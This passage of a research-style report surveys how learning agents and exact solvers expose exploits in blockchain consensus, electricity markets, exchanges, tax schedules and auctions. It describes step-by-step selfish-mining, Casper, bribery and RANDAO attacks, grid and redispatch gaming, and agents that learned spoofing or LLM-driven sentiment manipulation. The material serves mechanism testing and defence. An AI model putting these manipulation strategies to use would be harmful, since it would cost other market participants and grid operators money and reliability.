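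This qualifies the earlier advice to test against a very strong attacker. A result for the strong attacker applies to weaker ones only if the strong attacker can do everything they can, including behave honestly. An easy check is to run an honest strategy in the attacker's position.

Hou and colleagues made the honest miner a separate agent with a fixed strategy to repair the model. They also spaced blocks four turns apart, so that attackers had time to react to a published block before the next one appeared. The agents now had to plan further ahead, and the standard training settings gave poor results. The researchers trained them for about two million episodes, increased the spacing gradually, started games from positions that a selfish miner would create, and gave the agents a temporary bonus for keeping blocks secret.

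In the repaired model, an agent facing the optimal strategy for a lone attacker earned more by learning its own response than by copying that strategy. Two miners who both use that strategy are therefore not in equilibrium. With three learning attackers, none earned more than it would have by mining honestly. In one run, where each had 17.3 percent of the mining power, one attacker began to create more ties, immediately lost income and went back to mining honestly.

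This result is more convincing because the agents gave up selfish mining even though training gave them a bonus for secrecy. But their failure to find a profitable attack does not prove that none exists. The result is also weak evidence about a single large pool that attacks while everyone else stays honest, the case Eyal and Sirer's formula covers. Bai and colleagues analysed two selfish pools that do not know about each other and found that both can profit if each has at least about 21.5 percent of the mining power. With 22 percent each, however, they would have to wait 714 days for their first profit.

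### A sound voting rule combined with mining

SquirRL's most original finding came from two reward schemes that worked together. Ethereum's developers had designed Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget to run on top of mining and make blocks permanent by vote. Validators put down deposits and vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. If two checkpoints compete, validators should vote for the one on the longer branch. A checkpoint needs more than two thirds of the votes, and validators who back the loser forfeit part of their deposits.

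Earlier work had shown that honest voting is an equilibrium of Casper for validators with less than a third of the votes. Hou and colleagues gave one agent both votes and mining power in a simplified version of the system. It often used the following attack:

1. The agent mines two checkpoints in secret, the second on top of the first.
2. When the honest miners publish a rival checkpoint, it publishes its first one, and the validators start voting.
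3. It waits until the honest checkpoint has almost a third of the votes, then publishes the second checkpoint, which makes its own branch longer.
4. The remaining validators follow the rule and switch to the agent's branch. Its checkpoint passes two thirds, and the validators who voted earlier lose money for having obeyed the same rule.

The timing matters because the agent's checkpoint could never reach two thirds if the rival had already collected a third. The attack raised the agent's voting rewards by up to 30 percent compared with honest behaviour. It could also weaken the system over time, since honest validators who keep losing money may leave, which would increase the attacker's share of the votes.

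The equilibrium proof for Casper was correct, but it did not cover a participant who could also decide when blocks appear. The weakness came from how the parts were combined, as with the truthful auction and its bidding software.

### Fees, foresight and bribes

SquirRL treated every block as equally valuable. Bitcoin's block subsidy halves about every four years and will eventually disappear, leaving miners with only transaction fees. These fees vary from block to block, so a miner may prefer to replace a rival's valuable block instead of building on it, a strategy known as undercutting.

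*WeRLman* (Bar-Zur, Abu-Hanna et al., 2022) used deep reinforcement learning to study occasional "whale" transactions with very high fees, and found that variable rewards can make Bitcoin much less secure. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (Sarenche, Nikova et al., 2024) found that the WeRLman simulation gave attackers information that no real miner has. After each block, the simulation drew the next transaction and added it to the queue before the attacker decided whether to publish, so the attacker could choose to hide an ordinary block only when it knew a whale was coming. If an honest miner then collected the whale's fee, the attacker could use its hidden block to overturn that miner's block and compete for the fee again.

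Sarenche and colleagues wrote out this strategy by hand, and its profitability threshold matched the one for the WeRLman simulation. The threshold rose when they removed the foresight. They used an exact solver for this comparison, so the error came from the simulation, and any good search method applied to it would also have given a wrong result.

An attacker who receives the same amount for every block must lose money until the difficulty adjusts, as in the 40 percent example. When fees vary, the attacker can profit at once by capturing fees that others would have collected. In the researchers' model, a miner with 16 percent of the mining power can do this if ties split evenly and the subsidy is close to zero, and some existing pools are that large. The real threshold could be lower, because the model lets the attacker act only when somebody finds a block. To relax such limits, the researchers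 also trained an agent on fee patterns from Bitcoin's transaction queue and let it choose when to undercut and for how long.

Assuming that the other miners are honest is another simplification. A "petty-compliant" miner follows the rules except where nobody could detect a deviation, for example when it chooses between two equally long branches. *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025) describes one way an attacker can bribe such miners without contacting them. The attacker publishes a payment with a fee, which the honest miners include in their branch, and leaves it out of its own secret branch. Once the branches are tied, the attacker publishes a second payment with a fee. This payment is valid only if the first one never went through, so only miners who extend the attacker's branch can collect its fee.

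*Deep Bribe* (Bar-Zur, Dori and colleagues, 2023) used parameters estimated from Bitcoin's records and found that bribery lowers the threshold for selfish mining from 25 percent to 21 percent if half of the other miners are petty-compliant, and to 19 percent if three quarters are. These figures come from deep reinforcement learning, which may have missed better strategies, so the true thresholds could be lower.

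That uncertainty led some of the same researchers back to exact methods when they designed a defence. *MAD-DAG* (Bar-Zur, Tamar and Eyal, 2025) proposes a ledger that discards the transactions in both branches whenever two competing branches are equally long. An attacker then gains nothing from a tie, and a bribed miner does better by pointing to both branches and collecting the discarded fees itself. To make an exact solution manageable, the researchers simplified the subsidy rules in the attacker's favour, so the true threshold is at least as high as the one they calculated. With petty-compliant miners and highly variable rewards, the calculated threshold ranged from 11 to 31 percent, while Bitcoin's threshold under the same conditions was zero.

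### Manipulating Ethereum's random numbers

Ethereum has replaced miners with validators, but its rewards still depend on who gets to add blocks. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots and randomly assigns each slot to a validator, with probability proportional to its deposit. The assignment uses a random number from RANDAO, a procedure in which each new block changes the number in a way that only its validator can calculate in advance. The validator cannot choose the change, but it can skip its slot and leave the number as it was.

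Suppose one operator controls the last slot of an epoch. If publishing the block would give it 5 slots in the next epoch and skipping would give it 8, the operator can skip, losing one block to gain three slots. An operator who controls the last k slots can choose among 2ᵏ numbers, or 32 if k is five.

*RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, by Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), calculates how much an operator can gain by manipulating RANDAO. If every block pays the same, an operator with 20 percent of the deposits can obtain 20.68 percent of the blocks, or 3.4 percent more than it would without manipulation. This agrees with the exact calculation in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024). With 35 percent of the deposits, the gain is about 5.6 percent.

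Rewards that depend on several blocks in a row make manipulation more attractive. In one scenario, an operator who adds at least five consecutive blocks earns a bonus worth ten blocks, for example by distorting an average price that a lending program uses. Manipulation then raises the rewards of an operator with a 35 percent share by about 14 to 15 percent. The size of the bonus is illustrative, and there is little sign that anyone systematically earns such profits on Ethereum today.

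Without using a neural network, their program estimates the chances of moving between states by simulation and then solves for the best strategy. Long runs of slots at the end of an epoch are rare but take a lot of computation to simulate, so the program solves the problem twice, valuing these runs first at zero and then at more than they could be worth. The true optimum lies between the two results, apart from a small sampling error. Unlike SquirRL, this method can therefore show a designer how much an attacker might still gain beyond the best strategy found.

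Alpturer and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first, lengthening epochs, reduced the gain under every reward scheme they tried. The second is a fine for skipping slots near the end of an epoch, and it increases with the number skipped. In their example, the fine is 1.125 times a base amount for skipping only the last slot and about 2.34 times that amount for skipping the last two. A large enough fine makes honest behaviour optimal to within the precision of the calculation, but it would also penalise honest validators whose equipment fails near the end of an epoch.

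### Changes to deployed protocols

No deployed protocol appears to have changed its reward rules because of an attack that a learning agent found. The one clear case of a change came from Eyal and Sirer's pen-and-paper analysis of selfish mining. While Ethereum still used mining, the developers of Geth, its main software, made it choose randomly between equally long branches and cited the paper in a code comment. Bitcoin still favours the branch a miner receives first. However, random choice helps poorly connected attackers, who would otherwise lose most ties.

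Ethereum never ran Casper on top of mining, so there was no live system vulnerable to the attack that SquirRL found. MAD-DAG is still a proposal, and adopting it would require Bitcoin to replace the structure of its ledger. Ethereum's epochs are still 32 slots long, and its developers have discussed but not introduced a penalty for missed slots.

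## Testing electricity markets, exchanges and tax rules with reinforcement learning

Blockchain rewards depend on rules written in software, but a participant in an electricity market can also change the physical system the market serves. Switching on equipment lowers the voltage nearby and puts more load on the lines. If the grid operator then has to pay someone to correct the problem, that payment may go to the participant who caused it.

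### Causing a fault and selling the repair

Alternating-current grids need reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work but helps keep the voltage within limits. It is hard to transmit over long distances, so an operator has to obtain it close to where the voltage needs correcting. One proposal is to buy it from generators in a local market.

*Approximating Energy Market Clearing and Bidding With Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Wolgast and co-authors put a learning agent into a simulated market of this kind. The agent's only objective was profit. It learned to create demand for reactive power with its own electrical loads and then profit from supplying it, damaging the grid as a side effect.

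The simulated grid was a rural network with 97 connection points. The agent controlled nine loads and nine generators near the end of one line. The loads made up about 12 percent of the grid's load capacity, and the generators about 4 percent of its generating capacity. The agent could only decide how much power its loads drew at each moment, not what its generators charged. Each load could shift its consumption by about an hour and a half without changing the total.

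Every quarter of an hour, the operator's program worked out the cheapest purchases of reactive power that would keep each voltage within 5 percent of its normal value and each line below 60 percent of its capacity. The program treated these limits as absolute, so it would pay any price to respect them. The agent used this in a repeating attack:

1. It turned its loads up to full power, which lowered the voltage and filled the lines.
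2. The program had to buy reactive power to hold the voltage up.
3. The full lines blocked supply from generators further away, so the program had to buy from the agent's own generators.
4. The loads had by then stored as much energy as they could, so they drew less than usual until the agent was able to start again.

With these prices, a generator that supplied q units for an hour earned a profit of 250 × q² euros, so an agent that doubled the output of all its generators would quadruple its profit. For example, raising one generator's output from 0.1 to 0.2 units would raise its hourly profit from 2.50 to 10 euros.

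The researchers trained 15 agents from different random starting points and tested them on twelve unseen weeks of data, one from each month. In the baseline, the nine loads followed their recorded consumption over the same weeks. The agents raised profit by 323 percent on average. Line overloads rose from 3 to an average of about 2,216, and the voltage fell below its limit about 3,100 times. All 15 agents earned more than the baseline, though the amounts varied widely. The strategy therefore passes the study's new three-part test for an economic attack.

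The simulation made the attack easier in several ways. The researchers tripled every load in the grid because the agent's loads would otherwise have been too small to push the grid to its limits. The simulated operator also had no equipment of its own for producing reactive power. The experiment therefore reveals a weakness in a purchasing program with absolute limits but does not show that any particular grid is exposed. Researchers had suggested such an attack in theory, but nobody had demonstrated it. It is unlikely to occur in practice yet because reactive power markets are still a research topic, according to Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues (2023), in *ANALYSE*.

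A second learning algorithm, ACKTR, found no exploit in the same market, where another algorithm found a large one in all 15 attempts. If the researchers had used only ACKTR, they would have reported no exploit. *ANALYSE* presents tools that simulate the grid, the market and the communication network together, and warns that giving an agent too few possible actions can create "a false sense of security".

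Running several algorithms many times takes a lot of computation, because the purchasing program has to solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step. Wolgast and Nieße replaced this program with a neural network trained to imitate it, which cut training time about tenfold but gave slightly worse results. A tester who uses such a shortcut should check any attack it finds against the original program.

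### Increase-decrease gaming

In a better-known strategy, increase-decrease gaming, a power plant also profits from a problem it creates, by worsening congestion in one market and getting paid to relieve it in another. European countries generally set one day-ahead price for a large zone, as if power could flow freely within it. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator pays plants on either side of the line to change their output, which is called redispatch.

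Suppose a line between the north and south of a zone can carry 500 megawatts, and northern wind farms already fill it. A southern plant with costs of 50 euros per megawatt-hour sets the zone's price. A gas plant in the north has a capacity of 100 megawatts and costs of 60 euros, so it would normally stay off. It can do the following instead:

- In the day-ahead market, it offers its power below cost and sells 100 megawatt-hours at 50 euros. This displaces the southern plant and schedules 600 megawatts on a line that can carry 500.
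- In the redispatch market, it offers to buy the power back for 10 euros. The operator accepts, because wind farms save no fuel by stopping and would pay nothing.
- The operator pays the southern plant 50 euros per megawatt-hour to produce the missing power.

The gas plant makes 100 × (50 − 10) = 4,000 euros an hour without running, and the operator loses the same amount. Power comes from the same plants as it would have if the gas plant had stayed out of the market. The risk for the gas plant is that the congestion does not appear and it has to run at a loss of 1,000 euros an hour.

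Large consumers can do this too. A company that manages electric cars can schedule charging for a congested hour and then accept money to postpone it. Small consumers also have an incentive to do it. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (Silani and Tindemans, 2024) models large populations of them and proves that the game has a single equilibrium. The reactive-power attack, by contrast, worked only because the agent's generators had no nearby competitors.

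Power companies used increase-decrease gaming in California in the early 2000s, before any learning agent discovered it, and economists have analysed it in detail. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier simulations in which agents learned the strategy without any information about their rivals' costs or the network.

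Whether people call a trading strategy gaming depends on whose interests they consider. In *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Paterakis (2025) gave each participant two cooperating agents that traded across a local electricity market and a local flexibility market, where the operator buys changes in consumption. The paper presents the result as profitable arbitrage that improves efficiency, but van der Holst and colleagues class this kind of behaviour as increase-decrease gaming. A tester could settle this by measuring whether the operator's costs rise.

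Van der Holst and colleagues also modelled a remedy based on a type of Dutch contract that lets the operator reduce a customer's connection capacity for up to 15 percent of the hours in a year. By using this contract the day before delivery, the operator could cut its redispatch costs substantially, by 25 percent in one example, with little effect on the customer's profit. The model assumes that the operator and the customer know each other's objectives and costs, so a real operator would probably save less.

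### Learning across four markets

In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) used increase-decrease gaming to check a learning agent against a known answer, much as Hou and colleagues did with selfish mining. They used a published model of a small network with a day-ahead market and a redispatch market, for which other researchers had already calculated the equilibrium. When limited to the same choices as the published model, the agent learned the same strategy and earned 99.8 percent of the equilibrium profit, mostly through increase-decrease gaming.

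They then added two markets in which the operator prepares for sudden differences between supply and demand. The agent now had to make four decisions in order:

1. how much capacity to promise as a reserve
2. how much power to sell for the next day
3. what to offer for redispatch
4. what price to ask if the operator calls on the reserve

An early choice can affect profits several steps later. For example, capacity the agent has promised as reserve is no longer available for redispatch.

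With ordinary training, the agent earned much less than it could have. It settled on a compromise that worked acceptably in each market but did not coordinate its decisions between them. The researchers then trained another agent in three stages, for the same total number of rounds. It practised first with the reserve markets, then with redispatch, and finally with all four markets. Every stage included the day-ahead market. This agent earned considerably more. It used increase-decrease gaming when that paid well and turned to the reserve markets when wind or demand made gaming less profitable.

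Success in a simple version of a market is therefore weak evidence that the same agent will find exploits in the full version. Staged training helps, but the researchers chose the stages using their knowledge of which markets belong together, so the search could still miss an exploit that depends on a combination they didn't include.

Zobernig and colleagues also tried a new design in which the operator could use reserve capacity for redispatch. The agent earned slightly less than before, but the researchers believed that higher profits were theoretically possible and that the agent had more trouble connecting its actions with their results. Real companies might have the same trouble, or they might have more time and better tools. A fall in an agent's profit is good evidence of a safer market only if it searches equally well under both sets of rules.

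### Several learners and withheld power

When several companies learn at once, testers also need to know whether training has finished. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) trains bidding agents on a simulated network with 39 connection points and limits on the lines and on how fast plants can change output. Prices and profits fell for about 200 rounds and then settled. Stable prices do not prove that every agent has found its best strategy, so the framework also assesses exploitability, which is how much an agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

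High prices at the end of training are also hard to interpret, because they can result from learning errors as well as tacit collusion. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) study independent learners that interact repeatedly and observe their rivals' behaviour imperfectly. They propose several criteria for collusion, because comparing profits with those of a competitive equilibrium is not enough to identify it.

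A single company with a large battery can cause a similar problem. Suppose the battery can store 60 megawatt-hours and charges at 20 euros per megawatt-hour. The evening price starts at 100 euros and falls by 1 euro for every megawatt-hour the battery sells. If the owner sells all 60, the price falls to 40 euros and the profit is 60 × (40 − 20) = 1,200 euros. If the owner charges and sells only 40, the price falls to 60 euros and the profit is 40 × (60 − 20) = 1,600 euros. The owner earns more by using less of the battery, and buyers pay 60 euros per megawatt-hour instead of 40.

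A regulator can often detect a gas plant that withholds power to raise prices, because the price of fuel is public and shows roughly when the plant should run. A battery's cost of selling now is the money it could make by selling later, which depends on the owner's forecasts. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that this leaves grid operators with no clear test for withheld storage. It models battery owners as learning agents that adjust as the market changes, whereas much earlier work assumed they fix their bids in advance. In such a simulation, a tester can calculate what a battery would do if its owner ignored its effect on prices, and use that as the baseline for detecting withholding.

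### Manipulation in simulated exchanges

Spoofing means placing orders that a trader intends to cancel, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. A spoofer might buy shares, place large buy orders just below the current price, and wait for other traders to respond to the apparent demand. Once the price has risen, the spoofer sells the shares and cancels the buy orders. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, where the futures market regulator brought and settled 16 cases in 2020, one of them for $920 million.

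Researchers have used reinforcement learning to study spoofing since at least 2015, when *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard) modelled what encourages traders to do it. Later experiments tested whether agents given the goal of making money would manipulate the market on their own.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, the method behind MEVisor, to search for profitable lists of trades. Over 15 million simulated runs, the algorithm found that it could buy heavily early on and sell at a profit once trend-following traders had driven the price higher. This form of manipulation uses real trades instead of decoys, much like the attack on momentum investors described earlier.

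Mizuta repeated the search in a market where the program's trades had no effect on prices, which is how investment firms usually test strategies on historical data. This time the program bought shares priced below their underlying value and did not manipulate the market. A search that replays fixed prices cannot find this kind of manipulation.

The simulation valued any shares left at the end at their fixed underlying value, so the profit was not an accounting error of the kind described earlier. But the other traders followed fixed rules with the same random numbers in every run, so the program could fit its trades to that particular set of opponents. Mizuta ran the full search only once and did not test the result on new traders, so the experiment shows that a profit-seeking program can arrive at manipulation but not how often it would.

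In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested true spoofing in the ABIDES exchange simulator. The market had 1,010 other traders, including ten fast ones that predicted the price from the balance of buy and sell orders. Byrd first used a hand-written spoofer to check that spoofing was profitable there, then replaced it with a Q-learning agent that had only six possible actions, including buying at once, placing an order below the market price and cancelling open orders.

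The agent learned to spoof, at the expense of the fast traders. A second agent that could not place or cancel waiting orders still made a small profit without spoofing. Byrd also trained a neural network to detect the hand-written spoofer's sequences of actions and used this detector to guide two more agents. For one of them, Byrd multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a gain of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.8 counted as 200 dollars. The other became less likely to choose an action if the detector classified it as completing a spoofing pattern.

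| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score (0 to 1) | Average result of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner without waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Hand-written spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Guided learner, reduced reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
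| Guided learner, adjusted choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. They also avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but very large losses, which probably occurred when another trader accepted one of its decoy orders. But the fast traders lost about 47 times as much to the guided agents as to the learner that could not spoof. The guided agents may have found another way to mislead these traders that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only what the detector recognises. A fall in the victims' losses to normal levels would therefore be stronger evidence of good conduct than a low detector score.

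The agent's short list of actions contained everything spoofing needs, so it did not invent the strategy. The fast traders also made spoofing easy, since they kept trusting the order book after losing money every day. The experiment is more useful as a warning about legal responsibility. American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, and the regulator's guidance excludes trading that is only reckless. Byrd suggests that a firm whose agent learns to spoof by accident may not be breaking the law.

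In a later experiment, *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model that wrote social media posts. At each step the agent chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative the next post should be. A second trader read the posts, judged their mood with another language model and traded accordingly. Nobody told the agent what its choices meant or that the posts could affect prices.

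The agent's average daily profit was about 533 dollars without the posts and 803 with them. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader. The evidence is weak, because results varied so much between trials that the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the trials are independent. The second trader lost only about 2.50 dollars a day more with the posts, so if the agent's extra 270 dollars was a real gain, most of it came from the historical orders that the simulator replayed, which could not respond to what the agent did. Byrd also measured these profits on the agent's training data. A clearer test would use new trading days and a second trader that can learn to ignore misleading posts.

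### Shifting income between tax years

People respond to a tax schedule by changing when and how they earn. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy to study this in *The AI Economist*. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. They differ in skill, and each learns to get the most money for the least work. Another learning agent sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers.

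High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income. This saves money when middle incomes are taxed at a higher rate than the incomes just above them, as in the schedules the tax-setting agent produced. A simplified schedule might charge 10 percent on the first 40 coins, 50 percent on the next 120 and 10 percent on anything above 160. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 coins a year, or 128 in total. A worker who earns 40 coins in one year and 280 in the next has the same total income but pays 4 and then 76, or 80 in total.

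When rates keep rising with income, alternating raises a worker's tax bill instead of lowering it. With rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent on the same three bands, the steady worker pays 56 coins over two years and the alternating worker pays 80. As this would predict, Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a schedule modelled on American federal income tax. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier report on the project, had described the alternating pattern in the income of the most skilled worker.

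People often use this strategy in real life, for example by delaying a bonus or the sale of an asset until a year when they expect a lower tax rate. But it is unusually easy in the simulation, because workers have no rent or food to pay for and a year without income does them no harm. The model also counts only the total amount of work, so working twice as hard one year and resting the next is no more tiring than working steadily. Real workers would find such swings hard, and most cannot choose their income so freely. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much income people would shift under such a tax schedule.

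Despite the gaming, the tax-setting agent improved on a standard formula from tax theory. With four workers, its schedules raised the researchers' combined score for equality and productivity by at least 12 percent compared with that formula. The agent trained alongside workers who were already shifting income, so its schedules took this into account. It is therefore unclear whether the shifting defeated the purpose of the tax or only reduced the top earners' bills.

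In the simulation, raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins also reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The most skilled worker responded by buying less wood and stone from them. This effect was not an exploit, but the standard formula leaves it out because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income.

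As with selfish mining and the two-market electricity model, the researchers checked their method against a known answer. In a much simpler economy, where each worker makes a single decision, the learned tax rates closely matched the theoretical optimum. The larger economy has no known optimum to compare with. Zheng and colleagues state that their results are not ready for use as real policy. Rawat notes that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people respond only through the modelled actions. The simulated workers could not hide income, set up a company or move abroad, so a schedule that works in the simulation could still fail with real taxpayers.

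## Measuring what bidders gain by misreporting in auctions

Auctions are easier to test than tax schedules or electricity markets in that the honest action is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder, and a single number can measure how much the bidder would gain by bidding anything else.

The regret of truthful bidding is the most a bidder could have gained by reporting something other than its true value. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder who faces one truthful rival, and the rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of b then wins with probability b. In a first-price auction, the average gain is b × (0.8 − b), which is zero for the truthful bid and peaks at 0.16 for a bid of 0.4, so the regret is 0.16. In a second-price auction, the truthful bid gains 0.32 on average and no other bid gains more, so the regret is zero.

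This bidder knows only how the rival's values are distributed. If it could see the rival's bid before choosing its own, it would bid just above any rival bid below 0.8, and its average gain in the first-price auction would be 0.32. Researchers who train auctions usually report this larger figure, called the expected ex post regret, because an auction is strategyproof when every bidder's expected ex post regret is zero. Two published regrets are comparable only if they use the same definition.

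### How RegretNet searches for misreports

In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the auction that maximizes revenue from a single item. Nobody knows the best auction in general for two bidders and two items. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to design multi-item auctions. Their system, RegretNet, uses one network to turn the bids into each bidder's chance of receiving each item, and another to set the payments. It charges each bidder a fraction of the expected value of its items, calculated from its own bid, so a truthful bidder never pays more than that value.

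Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws a set of true values for all the bidders.
2. For each bidder, it starts from a false report and changes it slightly in the direction that raises the bidder's gain fastest. It repeats this many times, always measuring the gain with the true values.
3. It takes the gain from the best false report it has found as the bidder's regret.
4. It adjusts both networks to raise revenue and reduce regret, and increases the penalty on regret if some remains.

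RegretNet learned auctions that very closely matched almost every multi-item auction theorists had solved, and it could handle five bidders and ten items. An older method, which uses a linear program covering every combination of values, took 69 hours for two bidders and three items with only five possible values per item, while RegretNet found an auction with lower regret in just over nine hours.

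*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that the penalty's starting size and rate of increase control the trade-off between revenue and regret, so when a learned auction earns high revenue, some of it may come from rules that reward misreporting. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes a later design called ALGnet, which makes adversarial testing part of the design process. One network acts as the auctioneer and designs the auction, while a second acts as the bidder and learns to produce profitable misreports.

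### Why the measured regret is too low

The gain from the best false report that the search finds is a lower bound on the true regret, because a better report may exist. Gradient search is prone to underestimating regret because it climbs to the nearest peak, which may be much lower than the highest.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the error in three kinds of learned auction, each with three bidders and ten items. It measured each auction with its own designers' search settings and with those of the other two. The figures are in thousandths.

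| Search settings taken from | Regret found in the RegretNet auction | Regret found in the ALGnet auction | Regret found in the RegretFormer auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's measured regret rose 28-fold under ALGnet's settings, which take much smaller steps. RegretFormer's own settings started the search from one random misreport for each set of values, while RegretNet's started from 1,000. But ALGnet's settings gave the lowest regret in the other two auctions, so no single configuration is safest. Every figure is a lower bound on the true regret, so a tester can run several searches and keep the largest result.

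More computation also helps find regret. For an ALGnet auction with five bidders and ten items, a three-hour search found a regret of 0.15 thousandths, and a 217-hour search found 5.24 thousandths. The regret found had almost stopped rising by then, which suggests, but does not prove, that little remained to find.

You et al. propose a check that needs less computation because it changes the report on one item at a time. If a bidder can name 1,000 different values for each of ten items, there are 10³⁰ possible reports but only 10,000 that change a single item. The largest gain among them is also a lower bound on what the bidder can gain by misreporting, and it doesn't depend on step sizes or starting points. A gradient search that finds a smaller gain has failed. The check misses gains that require false reports on several items at once, so the researchers use its results as starting points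 for a gradient search. With a few dozen such starts, the search found better misreports in a few hours than random starts had found in hundreds of hours.

### Certificates and sampling guarantees

To rule out a profitable misreport, a tester needs an upper bound on what a bidder could gain by misreporting. In 2020, Michael Curry and co-authors showed how to obtain one for a learned auction. They replaced the parts of RegretNet that an integer program cannot express exactly, then rewrote the auction as an integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver can then calculate the most that any misreport could gain. Each bound applies to only one set of true values, whereas a machine-checked proof of an auction's rules can cover every set.

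More recent work applies such solvers to entire small auctions. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that every RegretNet auction in its comparison passed verification as fully strategyproof. For ten of the paper's auctions, the solver took between 21 and 100 minutes. If an auction fails such a check, its designers can add the profitable misreport to the training data and retrain, though these auctions did not need retraining. The paper suggests that RegretNet may need much more training with three or more bidders.

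A certificate for sampled values does not cover values outside the sample. Dütting and colleagues proved that the true average regret exceeds the sample average by at most a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For a fixed auction with gains between 0 and 1, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 1.5 million sampled sets of values to reduce this margin to 0.001, roughly the size of the smaller regrets in the table, with 95 percent confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the program finds the best misreport for every sampled set, but You and colleagues' results show that it often does not.

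In 2019, Maria-Florina Balcan, Tuomas Sandholm and Ellen Vitercik closed this gap for several standard formats, including first-price and generalised second-price auctions. Their method tests a finite grid of true and false values. In the opening example, a grid with bids of 0.35 and 0.45 but not 0.40 would give a regret of 0.1575 instead of 0.16. Errors this small are harmless, but a payoff can also jump when a bid passes a rival's, so a large gain could lie between two grid points. The three researchers proved that the largest gain on a suitably chosen grid is close to the largest gain overall, and calculated how many samples this takes.

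### Testing an auction that is already running

An advertiser can estimate its regret without knowing the auction's code if it knows what an ad is worth to it. It randomly assigns different bids to similar auctions, then compares the bids by the value of the ads won minus the amount paid. The platform sees everyone's bids but not their values, so it must pick a hypothetical value and calculate what an advertiser with that value would gain by bidding less. In 2019, Zhe Feng, Okke Schrijvers and Eric Sodomka treated the choice of test bids as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns only from the results of the actions it takes. Their algorithms use more of the auctions to test bids that look profitable, and report how uncertain the regret estimate is.

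Small changes in bids reveal only part of the regret. In the opening example, cutting the bid by 10 percent to 0.72 gains 0.058 in the first-price auction, about a third of the true regret. An advertiser can also detect a gain from misreporting much faster than it can confirm that truthful bidding is best. In the second-price version, the same cut loses 0.0032 on average, but the gain from a single auction typically varies by about 0.26, so an advertiser would need around 53,000 auctions in each group to detect the loss.

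A short test also misses delayed effects. If the platform sets minimum prices from past bids, an advertiser who bids low now may pay less next month. To measure this, the platform would have to vary an advertiser's bids for weeks and base its minimum prices on the altered bids.

Advertisers should rely on their own wins and payments when they run such tests, because a platform can distort what it tells bidders about the competition. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies this distortion in first-price auctions. The false reports do not change the current winner or price, but software that learns from them bids differently in future auctions.

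Large advertising exchanges, including Google Ad Manager and Xandr, have moved to first-price auctions. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) lists the fear that auctioneers secretly inflate the second-highest bid as one of the reasons. Truthful bidding has high regret in first-price auctions by design, and advertisers depend on software to decide how far below their value to bid.

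### Misinforming one's own software

A proof that an auction is strategyproof covers the bids the auction receives, but not what users tell the programs that bid for them. In the second-price simulation near the start of this report, a user gained by exaggerating their value to a no-regret learner, which judges its bids against the best fixed bid in hindsight. Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite in first-price auctions. Suppose two users have values of 1 and 0.5. The higher-value user's learner pays its own bid when it wins, so it keeps trying lower ones. Whenever it bids below 0.5, the other learner can win, and learns to bid higher. The higher-value user's learner ends up winning with bids of about 0.5, the price theory predicts for truthful bidders in a second-price auction, and neither user can gain by misreporting in the long run. Their proof assumes that the bids settle into a stable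 pattern and applies to "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose average payoff has been clearly worse than another's.

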